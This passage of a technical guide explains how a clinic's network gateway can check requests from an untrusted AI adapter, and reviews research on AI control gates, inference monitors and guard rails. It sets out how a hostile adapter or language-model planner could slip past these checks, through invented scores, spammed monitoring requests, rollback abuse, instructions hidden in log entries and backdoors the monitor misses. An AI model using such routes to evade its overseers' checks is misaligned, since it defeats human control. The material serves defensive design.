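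If reports include the twelve features, the vendor can recompute a sample of the scores to check them. A trusted process on the gateway could do the same. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a separate server to recheck a sample of language-model outputs. Such a server can run simple, slow code that people can examine closely, and an attacker has to compromise both it and the machine that runs the model. Recomputing would catch a false score from the clinic, but not false features. Including the features in reports also gives the adapter more room to leak data, unless the gate takes them directly from `flowstats`.

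The vendor also has to decide what a single gateway's report should trigger. If its server tells all 500 gateways to block any address that one gateway reports, an attacker who controls one gateway can cut every clinic off from a legitimate service. Requiring matching reports from five gateways makes this harder but delays the response to an attack that has reached only one clinic. The vendor could let each gateway act on its own detections immediately and wait for matching reports from other gateways before blocking the address everywhere.

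## Decision envelopes and the limits they are checked against

A decision envelope is the record that carries one decision, with the identifiers, digests and tags needed to check it. Control engineers also use "operating envelope" to mean the range within which a machine may safely run, and several security papers use "envelope" in that sense. "Validated limits" is a clearer name for that range. At the clinic, the adapter's request is a decision envelope, and `limits.json` holds the validated limits. The gate has to check both, because carrying out a genuine, well-formed request can still cause harm.

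### One request, field by field

When the camera scans the internet at 02:14, the adapter sends this request (with shortened digests, nonce and tag):

```
{
  "schema":       "request-1",
  "model_digest": "4be1...c07a",
  "input_digest": "91d3...5e2f",
  "action":       "slow-256k",
  "target":       "camera-02",
  "duration_s":   600,
  "confidence":   0.87,
  "sequence":     1182,
  "nonce":        "7c0e...b9d4",
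  "time":         "2026-12-05T02:14:10Z"
}
tag: e83a...16fb
```

The input digest is the hash of the camera's twelve features. The confidence of 87% is the model's score, not the percentage of such devices that are attacking someone. The gate supplied the nonce beforehand and sends a new one after each request. The tag is an HMAC over everything above it, placed after the closing brace so that the gate can verify it before parsing anything.

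The gate then works through these checks and refuses the request at the first failure:

1. **Size.** It copies the request into its own memory, up to 512 bytes.
2. **Tag.** It computes the HMAC with `request.key` and compares.
3. **Format.** It requires the ten expected fields, each once and of the right type, and a schema version that it knows.
4. **Nonce.** It requires the nonce that it sent last, and marks it as used in the same step.
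5. **Sequence.** It requires a higher number than the last one it accepted.
6. **Time.** It requires a time within 20 seconds of its own clock.
7. **Model.** It compares the model digest with the one it computed when it handed the model to the adapter.
8. **Input.** It compares the input digest with the hash of the features that `flowstats` reported for this device.
9. **Limits.** It looks up the action, target and duration in `limits.json` and `devices.json`, and requires a confidence of at least 0.8.

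If someone changes a field without knowing `request.key`, the request fails at check 2. The attacker in the table below is therefore a hostile adapter that has the key and computes a correct tag for each altered request.

| Field | Changed to | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `schema` | `request-2` | Check 3 refuses an unknown version |
| `nonce` | The previous nonce | Check 4 refuses |
| `sequence` | 1181 | Check 5 refuses |
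| `time` | An hour earlier | Check 6 refuses |
| `model_digest` | The digest of last year's model | Check 7 refuses |
| `input_digest` | The digest of the patient monitor's features | Check 8 refuses |
| `target` | `monitor-01` | Check 8 refuses. If the adapter changes the input digest to match, check 9 refuses |
| `action` | `block` | Check 9 refuses, because the clinic has not approved blocking |
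| `duration_s` | 6000 | Check 9 refuses anything above 600 |
| `confidence` | 0.79 | Check 9 refuses |
| `confidence` | 0.99 | The gate accepts |

The last row does no harm in itself, since the clinic responds the same way to scores of 0.87 and 0.99. But the gate can't detect an invented score unless it gets the real one directly from `infer`, the separate inference process. Check 7 catches an adapter that is still running release 41 after the gate has switched to 42, but not a hostile one that copies the expected digest.

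The nonce is enough to stop replays. The sequence number is still useful because a gap in it shows that a request went missing. The timestamp catches an adapter that froze for an hour and then submits an old detection with the newest nonce.

The gate must mark a nonce as used only after the tag passes verification, or anyone who can reach its socket could waste nonces. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), a design for carrying out AI agents' requests in the cloud, also guards against two copies of the same message arriving at the same instant. It reserves each nonce in a database table that can hold it only once, so the second copy fails.

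*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes another design, which signs each output of an AI agent in a record with a hash, a nonce and an expiry time. According to the paper, verifying such a record establishes integrity and origin, but not that the content is safe. The same is true of the first eight checks here, so the clinic's safety depends on the limits in check 9.

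### One encoding, and no unknown fields

Two programs can have the same values and still compute different hashes, because JSON allows the same data to be written in many ways. For example, a feature of 0.9 can also appear as 0.90 or 9e-1. A canonical encoding allows only one way. *RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines one for JSON: no spaces between items, field names in a fixed order, one form for each number and no repeated names. Numbers have about 16 significant digits, so a long random nonce has to be a string, or its last digits would change.

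At the clinic, this matters most for the input digest, which the adapter and the gate compute separately. Even the canonical form fails if one program stores the features as 32-bit floats and the other as 64-bit floats, because 0.1 then becomes 0.10000000149011612 in one of them. It is safer for `flowstats` to encode the features once and give both programs the same bytes.

Rundgren and colleagues require the receiver to parse the data before verifying a signature stored inside the JSON object, as Modelstamp does with its manifest. Placing the tag after the record lets the receiver verify the record before parsing it.

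Strict parsing is hard to get right. Ahmad and colleagues' governor, described below, is written in Go, a common language for such programs. Go's original JSON parser ignores capitalisation in field names. If a request contains `"target":"camera-02"` followed by `"Target":"monitor-01"`, the parser takes `monitor-01`, while most other parsers take `camera-02` and skip the second field as unknown. According to Trail of Bits' *Unexpected security footguns in Go's parsers* (2025), this behaviour has led to serious vulnerabilities, including some that the security company found in its audits.

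Go 1.27 added a stricter JSON parser. It reports an error for repeated names (Go's *encoding/json/v2 Migration Guide*) but still ignores unknown fields unless the developer sets an option (*Package json*).

The gate can catch all of these problems by requiring requests in canonical form, re-encoding the fields after parsing, and refusing any request whose received bytes differ from the result. A repeated, misspelled or unknown field would be missing from the re-encoded version, so the bytes would differ.

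Ignoring an unknown field is dangerous even when everyone is honest. Suppose a later version of the adapter adds `"only_if_idle": true` to avoid slowing a computer that someone is using. An old gate that ignores the field would slow the computer anyway. If the gate refuses unknown fields, the clinic has to update the gate before the adapter, but that is a small inconvenience.

Each type of message also needs its own label. In the nonce challenge described earlier, the adapter returns an HMAC over whatever value it receives. Someone posing as the gate could send the text of a slowdown request as the "random" value and get back a valid tag for it. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) prevents such mix-ups by adding a type label to every record before hashing it. The clinic's adapter could put `heartbeat` in front of the nonce before computing the HMAC.

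### When the facts change before the gate acts

A decision that was correct when the adapter made it can be wrong by the time the gate carries it out. *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (Sfiris, 2026) addresses this problem for online shops that sell to AI agents. The shop's decision envelope has three hashes: one over the request and the facts behind it, one over the result, and one that ties both to the version of the rules. Just before acting, the shop compares the recorded facts with the current ones.

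In seven test cases, Sfiris changed a fact, such as the price or the stock, after the shop had allowed an action. The shop refused to act on the old decision every time. Sfiris also removed five safeguards one at a time, and each removal caused the expected failure. Without the comparison of facts, a checkout went ahead at an outdated price. A version that read a record again after checking it accepted a decision that had changed from "blocked" to "allowed" in between.

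Sfiris designed the software, the rules and the tests, so the results show that the safeguards work against the failures they were designed for, but provide little evidence about attacks that nobody anticipated. An envelope can also be valid when the price recorded in it is wrong.

The clinic's gate normally acts within milliseconds, so the facts it checks rarely change before it acts. They may change if a request has to wait for a person's approval. Suppose the adapter sends a request at 02:14 to slow a reception computer and the administrator approves it at 08:00. By then, the computer's address may belong to a different device. The gate should store the digest of `devices.json` with the waiting request and repeat the checks if the file has changed.

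### A governor on a Raspberry Pi

*Autonomy in Check* (Ahmad, Ahmad and colleagues, September 2026) describes a working gate, called a governor, whose limits change with the situation. An untrusted planner, which can be a set of fixed rules or a language model, proposes actions, much like the clinic's adapter. The governor admits or refuses each one. A third program, the compiler, carries out admitted actions by choosing among prepared kernel settings, which only it can change.

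The planner can propose six actions, each with a fixed impact:

| Action | Impact |
| --- | --- |
| Monitor | 0 |
| Ask a person for approval | 0 |
| Return to an earlier approved state | 1 |
| Limit the rate of traffic | 2 |
| Request closer inspection elsewhere | 3 |
| Isolate non-critical devices | 4 |

The governor admits an action only if it meets all five conditions:

1. **Validity.** The action is on the list, and its parameters have allowed values.
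2. **Flow safety.** It doesn't restrict protected traffic. Requests for approval and returns to an earlier state are exempt.
3. **Resources.** It leaves at least 6.4 kilobits per second for protected traffic.
4. **Stability.** At least 500 milliseconds have passed since the last approved action on the same target.
5. **Proportionality.** Its impact is no higher than a limit that depends on the threat.

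The limit in condition 5 is

*limit = max(1, 4s · c(u))*

Here *s* is the severity of the threat, which the prototype estimates from dropped packets and full queues. The uncertainty *u* rises when measurements are old or inconsistent. The factor *c(u)* is 1 for *u* up to 0.5, then falls linearly to 0 at *u* = 1.

At a severity of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.4, *c* is 1 and the limit is 4 × 0.5 × 1 = 2, so the governor can admit a rate limit, which has an impact of 2. If the uncertainty rises to 0.6, *c* falls to 0.8 and the limit to 1.6, so the governor refuses the rate limit, although the severity is still 0.5.

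If severity runs from 0 to 1, as the factor of 4 suggests, the formula requires these minimum severities:

| Action | *u* = 0.4 | *u* = 0.6 | *u* = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit the rate | 0.5 | 0.63 | Never allowed |
| Request closer inspection | 0.75 | 0.94 | Never allowed |
| Isolate | 1 | Never allowed | Never allowed |

Isolation is therefore possible only at maximum severity and low uncertainty. The order of the actions is also odd, because closer inspection requires a higher severity than slowing the traffic does, even though it leaves the traffic limits unchanged.

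For each admitted action, the governor writes a receipt with the time, the action, a hash of the situation it evaluated and an HMAC over all three. The compiler verifies the receipt, changes the setting and adds the receipt to a log.

### Normal running and three attacks

The governor ran on a Raspberry Pi 5 that served as a gateway for three small Wi-Fi devices and connected over 5G to a university test network. Every second, each device sent ten short alarm messages, which counted as protected traffic, and one larger routine message. Ahmad and colleagues tried a rule-based planner and a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which ran on a separate graphics card.

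In 30 minutes of normal running, the language model produced 473 outputs. In 422 of them it proposed nothing usable, mostly because it wrote prose or badly formed data. The governor admitted 13 of the other 51 and refused 38:

- 19 had invalid parameters, such as a rate limit of zero
- 5 would have restricted protected traffic
- 14 had too high an impact for the threat

Half of the refusals were for malformed requests, which a current model would make far less often. The five refusals for protected traffic matter more because those requests were well-formed and would have restricted alarms. This run contained no attack, so it can't show how often the governor refuses an action that would have helped.

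In every test, 99% of the governor's decisions took less than 130 microseconds. The highest 99th-percentile time, 129 microseconds, comes from a test with only 51 decisions, so it is practically the time of the slowest decision in that test. Alarms arrived regularly in all the 30-minute runs, with and without the governor, which shows that the governor causes no noticeable delay but doesn't show that it protects the alarms.

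The first attack, context manipulation, suppressed the reports from two of the three devices, so the planner no longer had accurate information about the traffic. The uncertainty rose to 0.6. This shows only that the uncertainty signal reacts to missing reports, although Ahmad and colleagues count the attack as contained.

In the oscillation attack, the attacker tries to make the gateway switch constantly between settings, because each switch briefly leaves it with the wrong one. A test process sent 300 requests directly to the governor at twice the permitted rate, and the governor refused 149 of them for coming too soon, about half, as expected. The limit still allows up to two changes a second, which is far too many for a clinic that slows devices for ten minutes at a time. The governor also seems to have accepted requests from any process that could reach its socket. At the clinic, the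 tag would stop such a process unless it had stolen `request.key`.

The last attack sent bursts of traffic immediately after the governor approved a change, before the new setting took full effect. The gap lasted 2.6 milliseconds on average and let through about 1,280 bytes, so Ahmad and colleagues call the attack partly contained. Those bytes amount to roughly one full-sized packet, which can be enough to exploit a flaw. The gap makes little difference for the clinic, because its detector waits ten seconds for a traffic summary and lets far more through in that time.

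The tests never triggered condition 3, so they don't show whether its reserve is large enough. The reserve is 6.4 kilobits per second, twice what one device's alarms need, counting packet headers. Alarms from all three devices together take about 9.6 kilobits per second, so the reserve may be too small if it has to carry them all.

### Where the governor's rules fall short

The five conditions can block a harmful action, but they can't make the planner propose a needed one. If an attacker hides an attack from the planner, the planner proposes monitoring, which the governor admits because monitoring has no impact. The proportionality rule can even help the attacker. Suppressing two devices' reports raised the uncertainty to 0.6, a level at which the governor rejects isolation however severe the threat.

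The clinic can reduce this risk with fixed rules in the gate. For example, the gate could slow the camera whenever the kernel counts more than 100 new destinations in ten seconds, whatever the model's score. These rules add code to the trusted computing base, so they should be few and their effects harmless.

False observations can mislead both the governor and the planner because they get their information from the same program. An attacker who sends a flood of traffic using a reception computer's address raises the severity. If all the measurements agree, the uncertainty stays low and the limit goes up, so the governor may admit a rate limit against the wrong computer. Barbieri and colleagues describe a similar risk in PocketAgents, where an attacker can hide instructions to the language model in a log entry. The model can still request only the actions in its manifest. In both systems,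 the protections that remain are the list of permitted actions and, in the governor, the list of protected traffic, because neither depends on observations.

The 500-millisecond wait can also work against the defender. As the paper defines it, any approved action on a target starts the wait, including monitoring. A hostile process could therefore block most attempts to slow the camera by repeatedly requesting that it be monitored. Only actions that change the firewall should start the wait.

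Returning to an earlier state has an impact of 1, which understates its risk because the action is exempt from the flow-safety condition. If the gateway once slowed the address of an old camera, and that address now belongs to the patient monitor, restoring the earlier state would slow the monitor. A hostile planner could also use the action to lift a restriction on an attacker. The attack tests never triggered the action. A safer governor would check the restored state against the current list of protected traffic, as it would any new action.

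According to the paper, only the governor holds the HMAC key, but the compiler needs the same key to verify the HMAC on each receipt. The compiler must therefore either hold the key too or ask the governor to verify each receipt. If it holds the key, an attacker who takes over the compiler can forge receipts and could fill the log with approvals that the governor never gave. Forging receipts would give the attacker little extra power over the traffic, since the compiler can already change the kernel's settings. Replacing the HMAC with a digital signature would solve the problem.

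### Ranges for a model's internal signals

The governor limits what the gateway does, while TERMon, a small hardware monitor, applies limits to what happens inside the model. *TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) uses the term "behavioral envelope" for a set of ranges on eight numbers from each inference. Two describe the input, three describe activity in the model's inner layers, and three describe the output's confidence.

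The researchers set the ranges by running an intact image classifier on 50,000 ordinary images. Each of the ten image classes has its own eight ranges. The researchers allowed 1% of ordinary inferences to fall outside the ranges and split that allowance equally among the 16 upper and lower limits, so each limit excludes 0.0625%. TERMon flags an inference if any of its eight numbers is out of range, and raises an alarm if it flags two of the last three inferences.

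TERMon was tested on a model with between 1 and 500 random bits flipped in its weights. Of 18 damaged models with ordinary 32-bit weights, eight worked as well as before, and TERMon flagged about 1% of their inferences. The other ten lost 50 to 74 percentage points of accuracy, and TERMon flagged 66.5% to 100% of their inferences. The 18 models came from only three random sequences of flips, and the experiment used one classifier, so the result needs repeating.

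A hash of the weights would have caught all 18. TERMon ignores damage that has no effect, which is an advantage where reloading a model is slow, such as on a satellite. The clinic's gateway can reload its small model in a moment, so a hash suits it better.

TERMon is weak at detecting unusual or hostile inputs. It flagged 13.6% of pictures from an unrelated dataset. It flagged 16.1% of images altered to fool the classifier by one method of attack and 1.3% by another, which is hardly more than for ordinary images. These rates were low even though neither attack was designed to evade the monitor. A backdoor would also be hard to detect if it was already in the model when the ranges were set.

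False alarms also accumulate. If inferences are independent, a healthy model has about a 0.03% chance of a false alarm in each group of three. The clinic scores each device 8,640 times a day, so each device would raise two or three false alarms a day. Requiring four flags in six inferences would reduce this to about one every three years and still catch the least visible harmful damage within twelve inferences 94% of the time. In practice, flags tend to cluster, so false alarms would be more frequent.

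TERMon can't replace limits on actions. When the approved model flags the patient monitor for downloading a large update, all eight numbers may be normal even though the slowdown would be harmful.

### Guard rails for telephone networks

Sharma (2026), in *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks*, proposes matching the amount of checking to the risk of a decision. Sharma works for Ericsson, which makes equipment for mobile networks. The system scores each decision on six scales, such as how much of the network it affects and how easily someone can undo it. Service importance and suspicious timing count one and a half times. The total determines the check:

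| Score | Check |
| --- | --- |
| 0–4 | Carry out and log |
| 5–8 | Compare with allowed ranges |
| 9–12 | Ask one independent validator |
| 13 or more | Ask three validators and require two to agree, or all of them if the decision affects emergency services |

In Sharma's example, an energy-saving program requests permission to switch off a radio cell that has no traffic but provides the only emergency coverage in its area. The request scores 1 for scope, 3 for the type of action, 4 × 1.5 = 6 for emergency service, 2 because the program acts alone, 1 because undoing the action takes time, and 0 for timing. The total is 13, so the system sends the request to three validators. One approves it because the cell is idle, the other two reject it, and the cell stays on.

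The example works by a narrow margin. If service importance counted 1.4 times instead of 1.5, the total would be 12.6 and the system would consult only one validator. If that was the one that agreed, the cell would be switched off. Sharma acknowledges that small changes in the weights can move a decision to another level. Adding scores also lets a low score on one scale offset a high one on another. An absolute rule, such as the governor's second condition or the clinic's ban on slowing `monitor-01`, doesn't have this weakness, so it makes sense to apply such rules first and use scores only for the remaining decisions.

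Some of the fallbacks are too permissive. If nobody has defined a range for a setting, the check passes with a note in the log. If too few validators respond to a critical decision, approval from one is enough, so an attacker who can disable two validators has to fool only the third. But the system sensibly determines the type of action itself, so an agent can't pass off a shutdown as a harmless query.

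The proposal has no measurements behind it. Sharma recommends that operators run it in logging-only mode before they let it block anything.

### Setting limits and keeping them current

The clinic needs to know that its limits refuse harmful actions and allow useful ones. Refusals are easier to test. If the gate can slow any of five devices for either 60 or 600 seconds, a test can try all ten possible requests. The tests must include requests the gate should refuse. Sateesan and Dushku found that all the thresholds in an early version of TERMon lay inside the normal range, so the monitor accepted everything.

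The limits should cover the total time each device is slowed and the number of devices slowed at once, as well as each single request. Otherwise, a hostile adapter could renew a ten-minute slowdown 144 times a day and keep a reception computer slow permanently without exceeding the 600-second limit. The clinic can allow unlimited renewals for the camera, since a slow camera does almost no harm and the attack may last all night.

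To find out whether the limits allow useful actions, the clinic can run the gate in logging-only mode for a month and have someone review what it would have done. This gives only rough evidence, because even if the reviewer finds no harmful action among 60 approvals, the true rate of harmful approvals could still be almost 5%. Real attacks may also be too rare to appear during the month, so the clinic has to simulate some.

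*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a system that tries each action on a simulated copy of the network before taking it. The simulation could reveal, for example, that isolating a server would cut off the network's only DNS server. When acting on its own, the system can take only reversible actions and must prepare a script to undo each one. The simulation helps only as long as the copy matches the real network. A clinic with five devices can manage instead with a list of what it must never disconnect.

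Limits also go out of date. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) gives the example of a program that isolates a server because someone is renaming files in bulk, which looks like ransomware. The renaming is part of an approved data migration that nobody has entered in the program's limits, and isolating the server cuts customers off from a service. The example is hypothetical, and the paper doesn't report a test.

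Kang and colleagues take their remedy from self-driving cars, whose makers define the conditions in which a car may drive itself. Their design for security software defines the permitted combinations of device, time, data sensitivity and action. If information about planned changes is missing or old, the software may only propose actions, and a person decides. The software must also stop acting alone if staff can't undo its actions in a rehearsal. The design can temporarily widen the limits when an attack looks severe, so an attacker who can fake a severe attack may gain more powerful actions to misuse.

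A new device or model at the clinic can make the limits outdated. A score of 0.87 may not mean the same in release 42 as in release 41, so the threshold needs retesting with each release. `limits.json could` contain an expiry date and the digests of the model and `devices.json` that the administrator used to test the limits. If the date passes or a digest no longer matches, the gate would raise an alarm and continue with reduced powers. It could still slow the camera by itself, but a person would have to approve slowing a reception computer. An attacker who made the limits look outdated, for instance by keeping the administrator from renewing them, would weaken the defence without switching it off.
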